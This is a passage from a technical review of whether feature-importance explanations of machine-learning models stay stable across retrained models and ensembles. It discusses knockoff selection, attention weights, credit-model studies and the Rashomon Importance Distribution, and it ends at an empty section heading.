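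The same researchers trained five networks on each of two image collections, MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs), varying the random start. They scored every pixel value with gradients, LIME and DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input. They then averaged the absolute scores over a sample of test images and correlated the results between networks.

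The scores from each network's epoch with the lowest validation loss showed little correlation between networks. Averaging the scores over all the epochs of each run raised the correlation substantially on MNIST but only slightly on CIFAR-10. Averaging doesn't remove differences that persist throughout a run, and it includes early epochs, when the networks may be similar because they have learned little. Nobody knows the true importance of each pixel, so the test can show whether the scores are stable but not whether they are correct.

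Gyawali and colleagues also found that scores were less stable for features with weak signals or high correlations. The result for weak signals follows partly from their definitions. They defined signal strength as a feature's mean score over the five runs, and instability as the standard deviation divided by that mean. A low mean therefore raises the instability even if the standard deviation stays the same.

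### Three biomedical data sets

Gyawali and colleagues then applied the method to three real data sets, again with a target FDR of 0.2. The proteomics data contain 7,596 features for 675 people with and without Alzheimer's disease. The breast cancer data have 569 rows and 30 features, and the Pima diabetes data have 768 rows and eight features. They trained networks with 20 penalty strengths on each data set, which gave 4,000, 2,000 and 1,000 models, respectively. The two selected averages used 100 models, and they restricted the leverage draw to the quarter of models with the lowest loss.

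| Number of features selected | Proteomics | Breast cancer | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best validated model | 46 | 3 | 6 |
| Plain average of all models | 8 | 12 | 5 |
| Average of 100 with lowest loss | 60 | 16 | 7 |
| Average of 100 drawn by leverage | 61 | 17 | 6 |

These analyses used five knockoffs per feature instead of one. With one knockoff and $q = 0.2$, the 1 in the numerator of the threshold formula requires the analyst to select either no features or at least five. With five knockoffs, that term is 1/5, so the analyst can select as few as one. This is why the best validated model could yield just three selected features on the breast cancer data.

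On the proteomics data, the plain average selected far fewer features than the best validated model. Gyawali and colleagues attribute this to the many bad models in the training runs, which the simulation largely lacked. A plain average gives a bad model the same weight as a good one. Suppose one run in five is good and gives a true feature a $W_j$ of 1, while the other four give it random values with a standard deviation of 1. In the average, the true feature's signal shrinks to 0.2, while the noise has a standard deviation of 0.4. Null features get noise of the same size, and more of them fall far below zero, which raises the threshold. A bad model with larger scores than the others does even more damage because it has more influence on the average.

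Averaging over many models can explain the data worse than the single model with the lowest validation loss. Validation loss is still useful for removing bad models, but it is a poor guide for choosing among good ones. On the proteomics data, the number of selected features varied widely from epoch to epoch while the validation loss fell smoothly.

Gyawali and colleagues take the larger numbers of selected features as evidence of greater power, because every method had the same target FDR. This is reasonable but not proof, because the FDR is an average over repeated data sets and the false share in one analysis can be higher. If the 61 proteomics features include the 46 from the best validated model, and all 46 are true, the other 15 could still all be false. The false share would then be about 25%, which is consistent with a 20% limit on the average. The guarantee also depends on the quality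 of the knockoffs. Zou and Tian tested several methods on real smartphone sensor data with an artificial outcome, where they could only approximate the distribution of the features, and two methods frequently exceeded their target FDR.

The paper also describes both selected averages as more powerful than the best validated model on all three data sets. On the diabetes data, however, the leverage average selects six features, the same number as the best validated model, and the other average selects seven. With only eight features in total, a difference of one means very little.

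The leverage formula fails on the proteomics data. The best quarter contains 1,000 models, each with 45,576 scores, one for every feature and every knockoff. The matrix $Z^\top Z$ has 45,576 rows and columns but a rank of at most 1,000, so it has no inverse. The published algorithm can also compute leverage from an orthogonal basis, which avoids the inverse. But if no model's scores are a linear combination of the others' scores, every leverage equals 1, and drawing by leverage is the same as drawing uniformly at random. On the other two data sets, the candidate models outnumber the scores, so leverage can distinguish between models.

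If the researchers followed the published algorithm, the 61 features on the proteomics data came from a random 100 models in the best quarter. Those models did about as well as the 100 with the lowest loss, which selected 60. Most of the improvement over the plain average would then have come from discarding the other three quarters, which is much simpler than leverage sampling.

### Attention scores on sets with known key items

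Haab and colleagues studied networks that classify a whole set of items. In medicine, the set might be the patches of a microscope slide. The researcher knows whether the patient has cancer but not which patches show it. An attention network gives each item a weight, with the weights in a set adding up to 1, and predicts from the weighted average of the items. Researchers often read these weights as attributions.

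To check the weights, Haab and colleagues built sets of 250 items and recorded which ones were key. The items were random points in four dimensions, MNIST digits, or measurements of 27 proteins in single cells from breast tumours. They combined each kind of item with three rules for a positive set, which gave nine tasks. The simple rule requires at least one item of a key type, the AND rule requires items of two key types, and the XOR rule requires exactly one of those two types to be present.

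They measured an explanation's quality by the probability that a random key item gets a higher weight than a random unimportant one. Random weights score 0.5 and perfect weights score 1. They called an explanation bad if it scored below 0.65. For each task, they took the five settings with the best validation accuracy and trained 100 networks with each, using different seeds. They also formed ensembles of 20 networks, either from one setting or from several, and averaged the attention weights.

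The first column of numbers below gives the rank correlation between validation accuracy and explanation quality among networks with the same setting. The other columns give the percentage of bad explanations.

| Task | Correlation | One model | 20 seeds, one setting | 20 models, several settings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points, simple | 0 | 5.3 | 5.3 | 0.0 |
| Points, AND | 0.50 | 69.3 | 32.0 | 15.3 |
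| Points, XOR | 0.65 | 42.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits, simple | −0.03 | 1.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Digits, AND | −0.01 | 12.3 | 5.3 | 6.0 |
| Digits, XOR | 0.12 | 11.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells, simple | 0 | 6.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells, AND | 0.07 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Cells, XOR | 0.04 | 10.7 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Average | | 18.7 | 4.7 | 2.4 |

Accuracy was almost useless for spotting bad explanations in seven of the nine tasks. In two of the seven, every network had perfect validation accuracy, so Haab and colleagues recorded the correlation between accuracy and explanation quality as zero. Even in the tasks with clear correlations, keeping only the most accurate networks didn't remove all the bad explanations. With one setting for the digits XOR task, explanation quality varied by 0.83 among the most accurate tenth of the networks. At least one of these networks must therefore have scored 0.17 or less, meaning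 it usually gave unimportant items more weight than key ones.

Still, most single networks with good accuracy produced acceptable explanations. Bad explanations were the majority in only one of the nine tasks, and made up less than 13% in seven. An analyst who reads the attention weights of one accurate network will usually learn something true about which items matter, but she can't reliably tell whether her network is one of the exceptions.

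Ensembles reduced the share of bad explanations, averaged over the tasks, from 18.7% to 4.7% with 20 seeds of one setting, and to 2.4% with 20 models from several settings. Ensembles from a single setting failed badly for some settings, because retraining with new seeds doesn't help much when the setting itself tends to produce bad explanations. Mixing settings avoided this and did slightly worse only on the digits AND task, where the difference between 6.0% and 5.3% amounts to one ensemble out of 150.

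Averaging worked least well on the AND task with random points, where most single models were already bad. Haab and colleagues suspect that the models differed too much in which items they weighted, and suggest majority voting as an alternative. A single network with very uneven attention weights can also skew the average. If one network in 20 puts half its weight on one irrelevant item, that item's average weight is at least 0.025, while an even spread over 250 items would give each 0.004. The item could then rank first in the ensemble even if the other 19 networks gave it no weight.

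A network can score badly in this experiment even when its attention weights correctly describe how it combines the items. Many of the networks with bad scores spread their attention almost evenly over the items. Such a network can still predict well, because it processes each item before averaging, and the average changes when key items are present. But its even weights don't help a biologist find the important cells.

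Albuquerque, Yüce and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing the Interpretability of Attention Maps in Digital Pathology*, also found that single models often give acceptable explanations. They added misleading marks, such as text or red pen lines, to patches of microscope slides with cancer and trained attention networks on them, choosing the training epoch by validation loss. When the marks changed a network's prediction, its attention generally shifted towards the marked patches, although this depended on the type and number of marks. They didn't test ensembles, so their study doesn't show whether averaging would have helped.

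### Later tests with planted features

No one appears to have published a direct replication of the simulation by Gyawali and colleagues, but later work has tested parts of it. In *A mechanistically interpretable neural network for regulatory genomics* (2024), a standard network trained on simulated DNA with planted motifs reached almost perfect test accuracy, but its importance scores were noisy and unreliable under three attribution methods.

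*Recovery Rates Are Not Comparable Across Transcription Factors* (2026) measured how much the recovery of known DNA motifs changes when a model is retrained. For the protein CTCF, the recovery score had a standard deviation of 0.066 between training runs. The usual interval from resampling the data within one run extended only 0.019 either side of the estimate. A researcher who compares one best validated model with one ensemble could therefore mistake variation between runs for a real difference.

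Zou and Tian ran the closest later test of averaging itself. They simulated 20,000 rows with 500 features, where every fifth feature was true and had a correlation of 0.8 with the irrelevant features on either side. The noise had five times the variance of the signal. For each of several existing methods that combine networks with knockoffs, they averaged the importance scores over different seeds. The benefits were small and inconsistent. On the smartphone sensor data, averaging made selections based on SHAP less stable.

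Their own method, GRIP2, averages over penalties instead. During a single training run, it changes the penalty's strength and shape every 25 or 50 steps, records the size of each feature's weights just before each change, and averages these records. At a correlation of 0.8, it had the best combination of power and stability. Zou and Tian argue that a fixed penalty determines which of several correlated features a network picks, so training with new seeds repeats much of the same arbitrary choice. This fits Haab and colleagues' finding that mixing settings usually works better than changing only the seed. It may also explain part of the improvement that Gyawali and colleagues found, since their averages could draw on 300 combinations of depth and penalty. However, GRIP2 also scores features differently from the methods it outperformed, so its advantage may not come from averaging alone.

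Zou and Tian also tested the methods on mutations that make HIV resistant to drugs, treating a list compiled by virologists as the truth. They set the target FDR at 5%, repeated each analysis 50 times, and averaged the results over seven drugs. Stability here is the overlap between the sets of mutations selected in different repetitions.

| Method | Power | Actual FDR | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|
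| GRIP2 | 0.222 | 0.043 | 0.533 |
| Lasso with knockoffs | 0.191 | 0.037 | 0.514 |
| SHAP with knockoffs | 0.070 | 0.029 | 0.729 |
| MALD (gradient scores) | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.961 |
| DeepPINK (network weights) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 1.000 |

DeepPINK never selected anything, so it was perfectly stable. The methods with the highest stability found the fewest true mutations, so an analyst choosing by stability alone would have picked the least useful method. *SelectArena* (2026), a benchmark of 15 feature selection methods on 71 data sets, scores stability and the relevance of the selected features separately.

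GRIP2 found slightly more mutations than the lasso, but the difference of 0.031 is about as large as either figure's standard error. The lasso, a linear model, therefore did nearly as well as the best neural method on these data and much better than the other three.

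## Whether retrained models and ensembles repeat the same explanation

Researchers can measure how stable explanations are without knowing the true features, by retraining a model, explaining the same cases again and comparing the results. Several groups have done this since 2021 with credit, medical and image data. They found that explanations of single models often change from one training run to the next, and that explanations of ensembles change less.

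### Similar predictions with different explanations

Retrained models can make the same prediction and still have different explanations, as Brunet, Anderson and Zemel showed in *Implications of Model Indeterminacy for Explanations of Automated Decisions* (2022). If the models predict the same risk for a loan applicant, an analyst therefore can't assume that their explanations match too. A prediction is the value of the model's function at one point, while an attribution depends on the function's shape around that point. In the earlier two-feature example, models A and B both predict 1 for a row where both features equal 1, but their gradients are (1, 0) and (0, 1).

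To measure disagreement between predictions, Brunet and colleagues used epistemic uncertainty, the part of the uncertainty that comes from not knowing which model is right. For $n$ models with predicted probabilities $f_i(x)$, it is

$$H\Big[\tfrac1n\sum_i f_i(x)\Big] - \tfrac1n\sum_i H[f_i(x)],$$

where $H$ is entropy. If two models both predict 0.9, the result is zero. If one predicts 0.9 and the other 0.1, it is about 0.53 bits.

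They then trained models on three data sets about people applying for credit or insurance. They tried 408 combinations of model type and settings with three seeds each, and kept the 36 models with the best validation scores. They also trained the best combination 100 times, changing only the seed. For 1,000 people in each data set, they computed Shapley values under every model and compared the top five features for every pair of models. The table gives the percentage of comparisons in which the top five differed in at least one feature or sign. It also gives the percentage with a contradiction, where a top-five feature raised the predicted risk in one model and lowered it in the other.

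| | Credit card | Give Me Some Credit | Safe driver |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different top five, seeds only | 67.2 | 47.1 | 60.9 |
| Different top five, best 36 models | 90.3 | 69.8 | 89.2 |
| Contradiction, seeds only | 9.3 | 10.4 | 0.6 |
| Contradiction, best 36 models | 54.9 | 29.0 | 23.6 |

Changing the seed often changed the list of reasons but seldom reversed a reason's direction. The measure of list changes is strict, since swapping the fifth and sixth features counts as much as replacing all five. The 36 best models disagreed much more, but their different settings may not be the only cause, because they were also trained on different rows.

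Epistemic uncertainty did not predict well which people would get unstable explanations. Its rank correlation with agreement between explanations ranged from −0.17 to 0.23 on two of the data sets, and from −0.58 to −0.34 on Give Me Some Credit.

Brunet and colleagues also worked out when near-optimal models can contradict each other in ridge regression, which penalises squared coefficients with strength $\alpha$. If a feature has mean zero and variance $v$ and is independent of the others, its coefficient can be positive in one near-optimal model and negative in another when the best coefficient is smaller in size than $\sqrt{\epsilon/(v+\alpha)}$, where $\epsilon$ is the tolerance. Correlation with another feature raises this limit, as in the two-feature example.

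Differences between explanations don't always come from the models. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) report in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* that SHAP explanations can differ substantially between runs on one fixed model. Brunet and colleagues removed this source of variation from their comparison by using the same random samples for every model, so identical models would have received identical scores.

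### Ensembles that abstain

In *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021) consider any two-class model and any unrelated function $g$ that is bounded, continuous and piecewise differentiable. They prove that some other model assigns every input the same label as the first but has the gradients of $g$ everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip along the decision boundary. To build it, they add a constant to $g$ in each region so that its sign matches the label there, which leaves the gradients unchanged. Inside the strip, they shrink the function towards zero so that the pieces join.

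The two models in the theorem predict the same labels but not necessarily the same probabilities, so their validation losses could still differ if the loss depends on probabilities. The theorem also doesn't show how often the explanations of real networks differ. To measure this, Black and colleagues trained 500 networks with new seeds and another 500 with a single training row removed, on each of five tabular data sets. They compared the five features with the largest gradients in each network.

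| Share of top five in common | German credit | Adult income | Seizures | Warfarin dose | Taiwanese credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same case, different seeds | 0.27 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.67 | 0.76 |
| Same case, one training row removed | 0.49 | 0.89 | 0.25 | 0.92 | 0.91 |
| Different cases, same model | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.14 | 0.37 | 0.55 |

The last row is a baseline that compares one network's explanations of two different cases. On the German credit data, explanations of the same applicant from two networks agreed barely more than this baseline. On the other three data sets apart from seizures, the explanations were clearly specific to the case.

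Their remedy is a selective ensemble, which declines to answer when its members are too divided:

1. Train $n$ models with different seeds and let each one vote for a label.
2. Count the votes for the two most popular labels.
3. Calculate how likely a fair coin would be to split those votes at least as unevenly.
4. Return the winning label if that probability is at most 5%, and abstain otherwise.

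With five models, even a unanimous vote has a probability of $2 \times (1/2)^5 = 6.25\%$ by chance, above the 5% limit, so the ensemble always abstains. Ten models need at least nine votes for the winner, and 20 models need 15. The rule guarantees at most a 5% chance that the ensemble returns a label other than the one the training procedure produces most often, though that most frequent label can still be wrong.

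Among 24 single networks trained with different seeds, at least two disagreed about the label on 57% of the German credit test cases and on 4% to 10% of cases in the other data sets, which included two image collections. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never gave conflicting labels. Those with 20 networks abstained on 16.5% of the German credit cases and on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in the other data sets.

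Black and colleagues explained an ensemble by averaging its members' gradients for the majority label. On average across the data sets, this roughly doubled agreement on their main measures. Abstaining increased agreement further, mostly on data sets where the ensemble abstained often, such as German credit. Some of that extra agreement comes from leaving out the hardest cases, and those applicants get no explanation. Abstention also depends only on the members' votes on the label so, given what Brunet and colleagues found, the members could all vote to refuse a loan and the explanation could still be unstable.

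### Why larger ensembles agree more

A simple model explains most of this improvement. Suppose a feature's score in each network is the sum of a part common to all training runs and a part specific to one run, and that the scores from two runs have correlation $r$. Averaging $M$ networks leaves the common part alone and divides the variance of the specific part by $M$. Two separately trained ensembles then have scores with correlation

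$$\frac{Mr}{1+(M-1)r}.$$

On German credit, the rank correlation between single networks was 0.25. With this value for $r$, the formula gives 0.57 for ensembles of four, 0.83 for 15 and 0.97 for 100.

If $r$ is above zero, the correlation approaches 1 as the ensemble grows, so a large enough ensemble will almost always repeat its explanation when retrained. The repeated explanation is the part that the individual runs share, including any mistake that every run makes.

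### One thousand networks for each credit data set

Training dozens of networks takes a lot of computation, so Ley, Tang and colleagues (2023), in *Consistent Explanations in the Face of Model Indeterminacy via Ensembling*, looked for ways to get the same agreement between explanations with fewer networks. They trained 1,000 networks on each of five financial data sets. The networks for each data set had the same settings and saw the same rows in the same order, and differed only in the seed for their initial weights. The researchers left out dropout and weight decay, so explanations from more heavily regularised networks might be more consistent than their figures suggest.

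They compared four kinds of ensemble:

- Separate models: combine independently trained networks.
- Perturbed weights: make many copies of each network, add random noise to the first layer's weights or biases, and average the copies' outputs.
- Connecting paths: join the networks in pairs by paths of nearly constant loss and combine networks sampled along each path.
- Combined: sample along the paths and perturb each sampled network.

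Ley and colleagues used three measures of agreement. Sign agreement is the share of the top five features that appear in both explanations with the same sign. Signed-set agreement counts only cases in which all five features and their signs match, in any order. Its average is the chance that an applicant would keep the same five signed reasons if the lender switched to an equivalent model. Consistent direction requires every feature to keep its sign. They applied it to all the features because the top five nearly always satisfied it.

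The table gives signed-set agreement for SmoothGrad, which averages the gradient over many slightly noisy copies of a row. Each ensemble uses four trained networks.

| Data set (features) | Single | Separate | Perturbed | Paths | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HELOC home loans (23) | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.43 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| German credit (70) | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Adult income (6) | 0.29 | 0.48 | 0.54 | 0.53 | 0.61 |
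| Default credit (90) | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Give Me Some Credit (10) | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 0.82 | 0.83 |

On the HELOC data, the chance that two models would give an applicant the same five reasons was 6% for single networks, 25% for ordinary ensembles of four and 55% for the combined method. Even with the last of these, almost half of applicants would still see some change. On German credit, the combined method reached only 17%.

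The low German credit figure partly reflects how strict the measure is. Sign agreement there rose from 0.50 for single networks to 0.76 with the combined method, so two explanations shared nearly four of their top five features on average. The 70 features also include separate yes-or-no columns for categories of the same variable, so an explanation can change because one category replaces another in fifth place. Agreement on the full list was much worse. The chance that all 70 features would keep their signs was 0.00 with every method, while the equivalent chance on HELOC rose from 0.01 to 0.26.

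The combined method wasn't always best. With DeepSHAP, a version of SHAP for neural networks, signed-set agreement on the German credit dataset was 0.32 for perturbed weights, 0.27 for separate models and for the combined method, and 0.22 for connecting paths.

Ordinary ensembles can match the combined method if they are large enough. On Give Me Some Credit, using 20 separate networks raised the median chance of keeping the same five gradient features from 50% to 95%. On HELOC, an ordinary ensemble needed 12 separate networks to reach about 40%, while the combined method needed only two.

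Adding noise to the weights also risks removing real information, because it smooths the model's function and removes fine detail on which networks differ. Without known true features, nobody can check how much real detail is lost. In tests on several data sets, agreement could keep rising as noise increased even while test accuracy fell, so Ley and colleagues capped the noise at the level where accuracy dropped by one percentage point.

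### Different types of model

Ley and colleagues' networks all have the same architecture. *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation* (Thackshanaramana, 2026) compared different types of model on 24 data sets. For each data set and each of three seeds, the study trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression with default settings. It then compared their SHAP rankings on the test rows where all five predicted the same label, an average of 68% of rows. The rank correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons. It averaged 0.676 between two tree-based models and 0.415 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression.

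For 200 people in the Adult income data, the explanations for XGBoost (a popular form of gradient boosting) mostly highlighted marital status, relationship and occupation, while those for logistic regression highlighted education, sex and age. An auditor looking for sex discrimination would see a warning only in the logistic regression explanation, although both models predicted the same label.

A further comparison added neural networks:

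| Pair of models | Average rank correlation | Share below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear and linear | 0.827 | 6.7% |
| Tree and tree | 0.717 | 10.0% |
| Neural and neural | 0.552 | 34.4% |
| Linear and tree | 0.525 | 40.1% |
| Neural and tree | 0.509 | 48.8% |
| Linear and neural | 0.509 | 46.9% |

Thackshanaramana concludes that explanations disagree mainly because the models are of different types. The figures support this for linear and tree-based models. But explanations from two neural networks agreed only slightly more than explanations from a neural network and a tree-based or linear model, so retraining a neural network changes its explanation nearly as much as switching to another type of model.

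Several features of the study probably exaggerate the gap between trees and logistic regression. Logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate on average, so a strict tolerance would exclude it from the near-optimal models. Two models can also predict the same label with very different probabilities. The study also used one SHAP algorithm for trees and another for logistic regression. A check found little random noise in the algorithms, but this doesn't rule out a systematic difference between them. With LIME on five data sets, the gap was 0.078 instead of 0.261. Thackshanaramana attributes the smaller gap to LIME's linear approximation, which makes different types of model look more alike.

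The study also reports a correlation of 1.000 between XGBoost models with different seeds, and 0.369 between XGBoost and logistic regression, when all models were trained on the same rows. XGBoost's default settings use almost no randomness, so changing the seed produces nearly the same model, and the first figure doesn't show that retraining is harmless for tree-based models in general.

Thackshanaramana argues that more data won't close the gap when features interact. In a linear model with independent features, SHAP gives feature $j$ the score $w_j(x_j - \mathbb{E}[X_j])$, where $w_j$ is its coefficient, regardless of the other features' values. In a tree, the score can depend on those values. But a linear model that misses an important interaction also keeps a higher loss however many rows it is trained on, so validation loss will rule it out if the interaction is strong enough.

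### Stable heatmaps that contradict each other

In one study of image networks, explanations were very stable within each architecture but conflicted between architectures. Re Depaolini and Hasson (2026), in *Non-Identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks*, predicted how authentic people found 1,367 AI-generated images. They froze six pretrained networks and trained a small network on top of each to turn its output into a rating. They did this ten times per architecture, with different seeds and data splits.

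Their main attribution method, Grad-CAM, builds a heatmap from a network's last convolutional layer by weighting each channel according to its gradient. Heatmaps from the same architecture had average correlations between 0.78 and 0.99, so each architecture's explanation was stable. The researchers then averaged each architecture's ten heatmaps and compared the averages. These often highlighted different parts of the image, and agreement between architectures was generally weak, although it varied a lot from image to image.

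Freezing the networks makes runs of the same architecture agree more closely than they would after full retraining. The channels that Grad-CAM combines are identical in every run, and only the small added network and the data split can change the weights Grad-CAM gives them. A correlation of 0.99 means that the added networks learned to use the same frozen features in similar ways.

A second method masked small patches of the image and measured the change in the predicted rating. With this method, agreement between architectures was near zero, except for a correlation of 0.35 between VGG16 and VGG19, two closely related networks. Because masking was slow, the researchers used only one trained version of each architecture, so some of the disagreement may come from the random seed rather than the architecture.

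The two VGG networks also show that an explanation can be stable and still misleading. Their Grad-CAM heatmaps had a correlation of 0.99 between runs, and they predicted authenticity better than EfficientNetB3, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.56 against 0.50. However, people's authenticity ratings were closely correlated with their ratings of image quality. When Re Depaolini and Hasson controlled for image quality, the VGG predictions had almost no correlation with authenticity (0.01 and 0.03), while EfficientNetB3's had a correlation of 0.20. A psychologist who chose between these networks by prediction and stability would have picked one whose predictions mostly reflected image quality.

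Averaging the predictions of all 60 networks gave the best predictions, with a correlation of 0.73 compared with 0.64 for the best architecture. The researchers also produced masking heatmaps for this ensemble on a few images, which took several hours per image. They didn't build a second ensemble to check whether its heatmaps would match. They describe consistency as necessary but not sufficient for treating a heatmap as evidence about human judgment.

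### How agreement changes with sample size

Some disagreement comes from having too little data. In *Can we Agree?*, Poiret, Grigis and colleagues (2023) tested 17 types of model, including linear models, decision trees and boosting but no neural networks, on five public data sets and chose the three that scored best on each. They retrained those three on increasingly large samples, starting at 16 rows, and compared SHAP scores between cross-validation folds and between models. Explanations varied a lot below 128 rows and generally agreed more as the samples grew.

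The evidence is clearest for agreement between models. On the COMPAS, diabetes and Framingham heart data, explanations became more similar to a consensus explanation as sample size grew (rank correlations of 0.77 to 0.88). The consensus was the average over the same models at the largest sample size, so some of this convergence was inevitable. Agreement between folds also rose with sample size on these three data sets, but after correction for multiple tests the trend was statistically significant only on COMPAS.

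The other two data sets didn't follow the pattern. On a small data set about students, the models predicted almost perfectly and gave similar explanations even with few rows. On German credit, no model predicted well at any sample size. Agreement between explanations was high in the smallest samples, then fell, then rose again as the samples grew. The agreement in the smallest samples can't mean the models had found the right features, because they could barely predict the outcome.

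Bagging, which here meant combining the three chosen models, gave more stable explanations on three of the five data sets at large sample sizes. At small sample sizes, it didn't always help.

The threshold of 128 rows is specific to these data sets. In the two-feature example, a linear regression fitted to $n$ rows gives the irrelevant feature the larger coefficient about as often as model B beats model A on $n$ validation rows. At a correlation of 0.99, two regressions on separate samples of 128 rows would rank the features in opposite orders about 33% of the time. With 1,000 rows, this falls to 2.5%. At a correlation of 0.9, the rate is about 1% even with 128 rows.

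Sample size may also help explain why German credit, with only 1,000 rows, does so badly in several of these studies. It can't be the whole reason, since Ley and colleagues found even lower signed-set agreement on default credit, which has about 30,000 rows.

### What more data and more agreement can't settle

Some explanations remain ambiguous however much data an analyst collects. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) gives a short argument for this. Let $o$ be everything the data record and $z$ a hidden trait or mechanism. Any proposed link $q(z \mid o)$ between them gives a joint distribution

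$$p_q(o, z) = p(o)\,q(z \mid o),$$

and summing over $z$ always returns the same $p(o)$. Two explanations with different links therefore fit the records equally well, and even perfect knowledge of $p(o)$ can't separate them.

For example, suppose people who have held one job for many years repay their loans more often. The reason could be a steady income or a cautious character. If the lender records neither, both explanations fit the data, and another million loans with the same columns won't distinguish them. The lender needs a new measurement or an experiment.

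A penalty or another modelling choice can still make every training run produce the same explanation, but then that choice, rather than the data, determined it.

Marx et al. (2022), in *But Are You Sure?*, aim for correctness rather than measuring how much explanations vary across retrained models. They construct a set of explanations that, with high probability, includes the explanation of the unknown model that generated the data. Retraining alone can't provide this guarantee.

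## Averaging predictions or averaging explanations

An analyst who has trained several near-optimal models can average their predictions and explain the combined model, or explain each model and average the importance scores. The two approaches give the same numbers for some importance measures but not for leave-one-feature-out importance, where the evidence so far favours averaging the predictions.

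### Two models and two averages

In the earlier two-feature example, model A predicts the outcome with $x_1$ and model B predicts it with $x_2$. Only $x_1$ matters, but the features have a correlation of 0.99. The table gives the permutation importance of the features.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 2 | 0 |
| Model B | 0 | 1.98 |
| Explanation averaging | 1 | 0.99 |
| Prediction averaging | 0.505 | 0.495 |

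Shuffling $x_1$ disrupts all of model A's prediction but only half of the averaged model's, because $x_2$ still supplies the other half. This halves the error and quarters the squared error, so the score falls from 2 to about 0.5. Averaging the separate scores of 2 and 0 gives 1. With either method, the irrelevant feature scores almost as high as the relevant one.

The two averages can also disagree about whether a feature matters. In the simulation by Ewald and colleagues, a linear model gave two irrelevant, almost identical features the coefficients 0.36 and −0.36, and each feature had a permutation importance of about 0.26. If another training run reversed the signs, each feature would again score about 0.26, and averaging the explanations would leave that score unchanged. Averaging the predictions would cancel the coefficients, so both features would score zero.

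Averaging the models' predictions and then taking the gradient gives the same result as averaging the models' gradients, because the derivative of an average is the average of the derivatives. The same holds for integrated gradients, as Paillard, Reyero Lobo and colleagues show in *Aggregate Models, Not Explanations* (2026), and for SHAP values based on the model's expected output. The two results can differ if the analyst takes absolute values before averaging the explanations. For example, attributions of 1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values average to 1.

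### The Rashomon Importance Distribution

The main method for averaging explanations comes from *The Rashomon Importance Distribution*, by Donnelly, Rudin and colleagues (2023). They developed it because the Rashomon set itself is unstable. Across 500 resamples of a 124-row data set, the number of near-optimal decision trees ranged from ten to more than ten thousand. In one resample, every near-optimal tree relied on a certain feature, but in another, some didn't.

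Their method, RID, averages over both the resamples and the models:

1. Draw a bootstrap sample, meaning $n$ rows drawn at random with replacement from the original $n$.
2. Find every near-optimal model for that sample.
3. Compute the importance of feature $j$ in each of these models.
4. For each possible value $k$, compute the share of models in which the importance is at most $k$.
5. Repeat for $B$ samples and average the shares.

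In symbols, with $\mathcal{R}_b$ for the Rashomon set of sample $b$ and $\phi_j(f)$ for the importance of feature $j$ in model $f$,

$$\widehat{\mathrm{RID}}_j(k) = \frac1B\sum_{b=1}^B \frac{\#\{f\in\mathcal{R}_b : \phi_j(f)\le k\}}{\#\mathcal{R}_b}.$$

The result is a whole distribution, from which the analyst can calculate the average importance or the probability that the importance is above zero. Each sample has equal weight, however many models it yields. Suppose a feature's importance is zero or negative in 8 of 10 trees for one sample and in 2,000 of 10,000 trees for another. RID puts the probability of zero or negative importance at $(0.8 + 0.2)/2 = 0.5$. Pooling all the trees would give about 0.2, because almost all of them come from the second sample.

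### What RID guarantees

One guarantee tells the analyst how many samples to draw. If

$$B \ge \frac{1}{2t^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta},$$

then at any chosen $k$, the estimate is within $t$ of the value that infinitely many samples would give, with probability at least $1-\delta$. For $t = 0.075$, 471 samples are enough for 99% confidence. (Donnelly and colleagues give 90% for this example, but their formula requires only 267 samples for that.) This guarantee covers the stability of the calculation, not its correctness.

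The other guarantee does concern correctness. RID converges to the importance distribution of the true process if the losses of the near-optimal models approach those of the true process, assuming that models close to the true process in loss are also close to it in importance. Donnelly and colleagues show that this assumption holds for linear models, with coefficients as the importance scores.

Nearly identical features can make that convergence very slow. In the two-feature example, a tolerance of 0.01 allows coefficient errors of 0.71, and limiting them to 0.1 would require a tolerance of about 0.0002. An analyst with a few hundred rows can't measure losses that precisely.

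### Simulations, an HIV data set and computing limits

Donnelly and colleagues tested RID on four simulated processes. In one of them, the outcome is 1 if $X_1 = X_2$ or $X_5 = 1$, so three of the six features matter. RID and four other methods separated the relevant features from the irrelevant ones in all four simulations. Three of the other methods used random forests and took the median score over 500 bootstrap samples. A random forest was therefore enough just to find the relevant features in these simulations.

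RID did better at estimating how much each feature matters. The researchers computed an interval for each feature from one data set, then drew 500 new data sets and calculated each feature's importance in the true formula. The RID intervals contained 95% of these values. Each competing method had at least one feature whose interval almost never contained the true value. Wider intervals are more likely to contain the true value, and RID's intervals include two sources of variation, so the 95% doesn't by itself show that they are precise.

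A separate test measured stability across 50 independent data sets. For the noisy processes, the median overlap between RID intervals was 0.69, on a scale where 1 means identical. The median was below 0.55 for two methods that used the Rashomon set without resampling.

Donnelly and colleagues also applied RID to 14,614 HIV-infected cells from two donors, to find which of 100 variables predict high levels of viral RNA. The gene LINC00486, which no earlier work had linked to HIV, ranked first, with a 78.4% probability of positive importance. They describe this as strong evidence that good models need the gene. But in 96.2% of the bootstrap samples, at least one near-optimal tree gave it an importance of zero or less, so the gene is often useful but not indispensable. Resampling cells from only two donors also can't show how much the result would vary between people.

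RID needs the whole Rashomon set for every bootstrap sample. The simulations alone involved 10.8 million trees. In 2023, researchers could compute Rashomon sets only for decision trees, linear models and generalised linear models, which extend linear regression to outcomes such as yes or no.

### Later extensions of RID

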